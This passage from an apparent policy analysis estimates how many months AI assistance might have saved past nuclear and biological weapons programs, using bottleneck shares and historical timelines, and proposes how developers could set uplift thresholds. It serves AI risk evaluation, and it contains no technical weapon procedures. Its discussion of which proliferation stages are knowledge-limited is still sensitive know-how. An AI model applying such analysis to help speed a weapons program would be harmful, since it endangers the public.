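| Iraq, biological | Perhaps 10 years to a weapon that would have worked well | Knowledge-limited: poor weapons | 0.2 to 0.6 | Low: half of the four or so years still needed in 1991. High: all four, plus two of earlier learning |
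| Soviet transfer to Stepnogorsk | 5 years, for one stage | Knowledge-limited: skill, local experiments. Organisational: late visit | 0.2 to 0.6 | Low: fewer rounds of experiments. High: adds two years without experienced colleagues |
| Libya; Project Coast | No finishing date | Knowledge-limited and organisational: too few engineers; no clear aim | None | Advice might have raised the chance of success slightly |

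The nuclear programs spent most of their time building plants and waiting for fissile material, so even their high values stay below one half. The biological values are higher because lack of skill delayed those programs longer than construction did, but there are only two of them, both based on thin records. The dates at Stepnogorsk, for example, are uncertain. NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center* says that specialists and equipment arrived between 1984 and 1987 and that the work was finished by 1988, several years later than in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account. If NTI is right, five years passed between the accident and the first arrivals, and more of the delay was organisational.

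If we count from the discovery of fission, the Manhattan Project's high value rises to about 0.4, because the Americans spent two years considering a bomb that could not have worked.

### Months saved in two programs

South Africa's nuclear program took about 102 months to produce an armed device. Iraq's biological program would have taken about 120, if the inspectors' "years" meant roughly four more. The formula gives these savings, in months:

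| Program | Knowledge work twice as fast | 20 times as fast | 200 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, *k* = 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| South Africa, *k* = 0.3 | 15 | 29 | 30 |
| Iraq, *k* = 0.2 | 12 | 23 | 24 |
| Iraq, *k* = 0.6 | 36 | 68 | 72 |

A model that works 200 times as fast saves at most three or four months more than one that works 20 times as fast. Using the high share instead of the low one triples the saving in every column.

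The South African figures already allow for parallel work, because *k* leaves out the designers, whose devices had to wait for uranium. Adding the designers' three years to both the knowledge work and the total would raise the high share from 0.3 to 0.48 and make the largest possible saving appear to be 49 months instead of about 30.

Saving 30 months at the plant would have brought the uranium forward to spring 1977, about when the first device was ready. Any further saving there would have produced a complete device sooner only if the design work had also gone faster.

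We can make only a rough correction from the Iraqi record. Production began almost two years before Kamel chose the munitions, so help with production alone would probably not have brought the finishing date forward. The choice of finishing date matters more. If we count to January 1991, when Iraq had filled its weapons, the baseline falls below six years and most of the knowledge-limited delay disappears, because Iraq had not yet tried to fix the faults.

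In software development, a large speedup at one stage has produced a small one overall. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tools wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 1.3 times as much finished software. The formula gives that result if writing code was about a quarter of the work.

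Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra AI output makes up for scarce human effort, is 0.25. Amdahl's law corresponds to 0.5. A lower elasticity means tighter bottlenecks, so the savings in the table may be too high. But Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software. According to Quartz, some of the gap may also be a time lag, since developers may release code months after writing it.

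### What AI might change

A short answer could save the most time when a program is choosing between routes, perhaps up to four years in Pakistan's case. But an adviser would need accurate information about local industry, and the government would have to be ready to act on the answer.

Diagnosing faults depends on measurements as well as reasoning. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) cites models that interpret one kind of X-ray measurement about 100 times faster than the standard method. It proposes a system that uses such predictions only when the model's confidence is high, and otherwise calls for a real measurement. A program that used AI in this way would spend less time interpreting its data, but its pace would then depend on how quickly staff could take the next measurement.

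Training is slower still. *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea interview, describes how leading civilian virologists at Vector, a Soviet institute, needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with trainers from another facility. It also describes British scientists who could not match a Soviet laser laboratory's measurements until a visitor showed them the trick. They then practised for about a year before they could do it themselves. They might have learned the trick sooner from an AI model, but they would still have had to practise it.

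She adds that turning a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist takes five to ten years. The estimate probably describes training a designer for an established laboratory. It is a poor guide to a first weapon, since the three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible design in about three person-years.

AI could help managers keep schedules and notice duplicated work, if they want accurate information. According to Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, Hussein Kamel asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team in 1987 how long the first machine would take. The team head thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush a costly part cracked on its first test run. An AI model could have given Kamel the two-year estimate, but someone who worked for him already had it. Eden and colleagues note that fearful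 scientists in Libya also gave their ruler unrealistic timelines.

AI advice could do less to speed up plant construction and material production. It might help the staff draw plans and schedule work faster, but they would still have to obtain equipment, build the plant, and run it until it had produced enough material.

### Objections to using old programs

#### Today's states start further ahead

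A state that starts now has better computers, more trained scientists and more published research than Iraq had in 1985, so the old baseline may be too long. Hymans cites a former head of Israeli military intelligence who wrote that almost any industrialised country could now build a nuclear weapon in four to five years.

Forecasts based on this reasoning have done badly. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted that Iran would have a nuclear weapon by 2000. The predicted date then moved to 2005, 2010 and 2015. The slowdown after 1970 also counts against this reasoning, and *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* reports that the slowdown still appears when the cases are coded in other ways. A modern program also faces export controls, which in Hymans's view became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s.

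Most of the slow programs were in states with weak institutions, though, so the average is a poor guide to how long a well-run industrial state would take. The five years in Brown and colleagues' model may be a better baseline for such a state. AI would have less time to save from that baseline, because the managers in the model know every task in advance.

The objection is stronger for biology, where the tools have changed more. Lynn Eden, introducing a 2016 roundtable with colleagues, asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge would still hold with the new gene-editing methods. Nobody has shown that these methods remove the need for practical skill, but an evaluator should probably shorten the laboratory stages of an old biological baseline.

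#### The classes are not fixed

The estimates of *k* assume that AI can't shorten material-limited or organisational delays. But AI might shorten organisational delays by replacing scientists, which would leave fewer people to coordinate and keep from talking to each other. It might also run experiments itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a self-driving laboratory as a cycle in which software chooses an experiment, automated equipment runs it, and the results determine the next one.

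This is a good reason to revise *k* as AI improves, but current laboratories justify only a modest revision. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that self-driving laboratories still depend on search spaces that people have limited in advance, and that their recovery from faults is immature. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) adds that experiments are expensive and their results can be noisy and slow to arrive.

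Published speedups for self-driving laboratories also need to be converted into time saved before anyone uses them in a timeline. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that measure how many fewer experiments a laboratory needs to reach a goal. Halving the number of experiments halves a project's duration only if experiments take up all the time. At Stepnogorsk, halving the three years of local experiments would have cut a five-year transfer to three and a half years, if nothing else had held it up.

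Replacing scientists with AI would help less in nuclear programs, where most workers have been builders, miners and plant operators. It would not have helped Iraq before 1987, because the government had not yet committed to building a plant.

#### AI could open a new route

Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that America's own research used to be a good guide to what its rivals could do but may no longer be. AI systems can cheaply try a great many ideas, including ones nobody has thought of. At the pace of progress between 1994 and 2016, it would have taken until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as AI has.

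Past durations can't rule out that kind of surprise. The argument is strongest where people can check an answer easily, which Generous and colleagues make a condition of their main example. It is weaker for a production process, since someone has to build equipment to find out whether the process works. A new route to a nuclear weapon would still need fissile material.

The histories provide almost no baseline for novel biological weapons, since even the Soviet program produced none from engineered organisms. An evaluator should estimate how much AI changes the chance of success separately from how many months it saves, because averaging the two together would hide a small probability of a very bad outcome.

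#### Faster work changes the chance of detection

A shorter program is easier to keep hidden, and outsiders who notice it may have less time to respond. But hurrying can make a program more visible. Hymans writes that Kamel bought sensitive materials so blatantly that even inattentive monitors had noticed by the end of the 1980s. AI may also help monitors, a possibility that Allison and Herzog's simulation includes.

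The danger depends on when AI saves time as well as how much it saves. Suppose other governments would normally discover a program two years before it finished. If AI saves six months before the discovery, they still have two years to respond, but if it saves six months afterwards, they have only 18 months. Evaluators could report separately how much of the saving comes after the likely point of discovery, though that point will often be a guess.

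### How an evaluator could use the estimates

An evaluator could state the result this way: "For a state like South Africa in 1971, a first nuclear device takes about 102 months without the model. Choosing an enrichment process and getting it to work takes 10 to 30 of those months. A model that doubles the pace of this work saves 5 to 15 months." Readers could then dispute the baseline, the delay or the speedup separately.

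The developer would still have to decide how many months saved are too many, and should do so before seeing the results. If Anthropic had defined "substantially" in 2025 as a saving of 24 months, a result of 5 to 15 months would fall below the threshold. If the threshold were 12 months, it would fall within that range. The company could then treat the threshold as crossed until better evidence narrowed the range, which seems the safer rule when the harm could be very large.

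In the Iraqi biological example, at a speedup of 20, the estimate differs by 45 months depending on whether *k* is 0.2 or 0.6. This suggests that once a model is clearly very fast at a task, further speed tests are less useful than asking former program staff, or people who run similar civilian plants, how often such tasks hold up everything else.

The baseline should include the program's politics. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that political scientists often neglect the technical factors that determine how quickly a state can get the bomb, while technical studies often neglect the political ones. Hymans argues that policymakers should heavily discount any intelligence estimate that ignores the quality of management. An evaluator could use separate baselines for well-run and badly run programs, since an average would describe neither.

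The baseline also depends on which other AI models are available. If a model saves ten months but a freely available one would have saved eight, the uplift is two months. The other eight months are still saved, so a developer that updates its comparison every year could find little uplift each time while programs become much faster. Comparing against the AI models of 2023, as Anthropic's current text does, avoids this problem. A developer could report uplift against both current and 2023 models.

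Anthropic's policy already provides for published Risk Reports and external review of them. A reviewer who received the baseline, the share and the speedup as separate numbers could change any one and recalculate the months saved.
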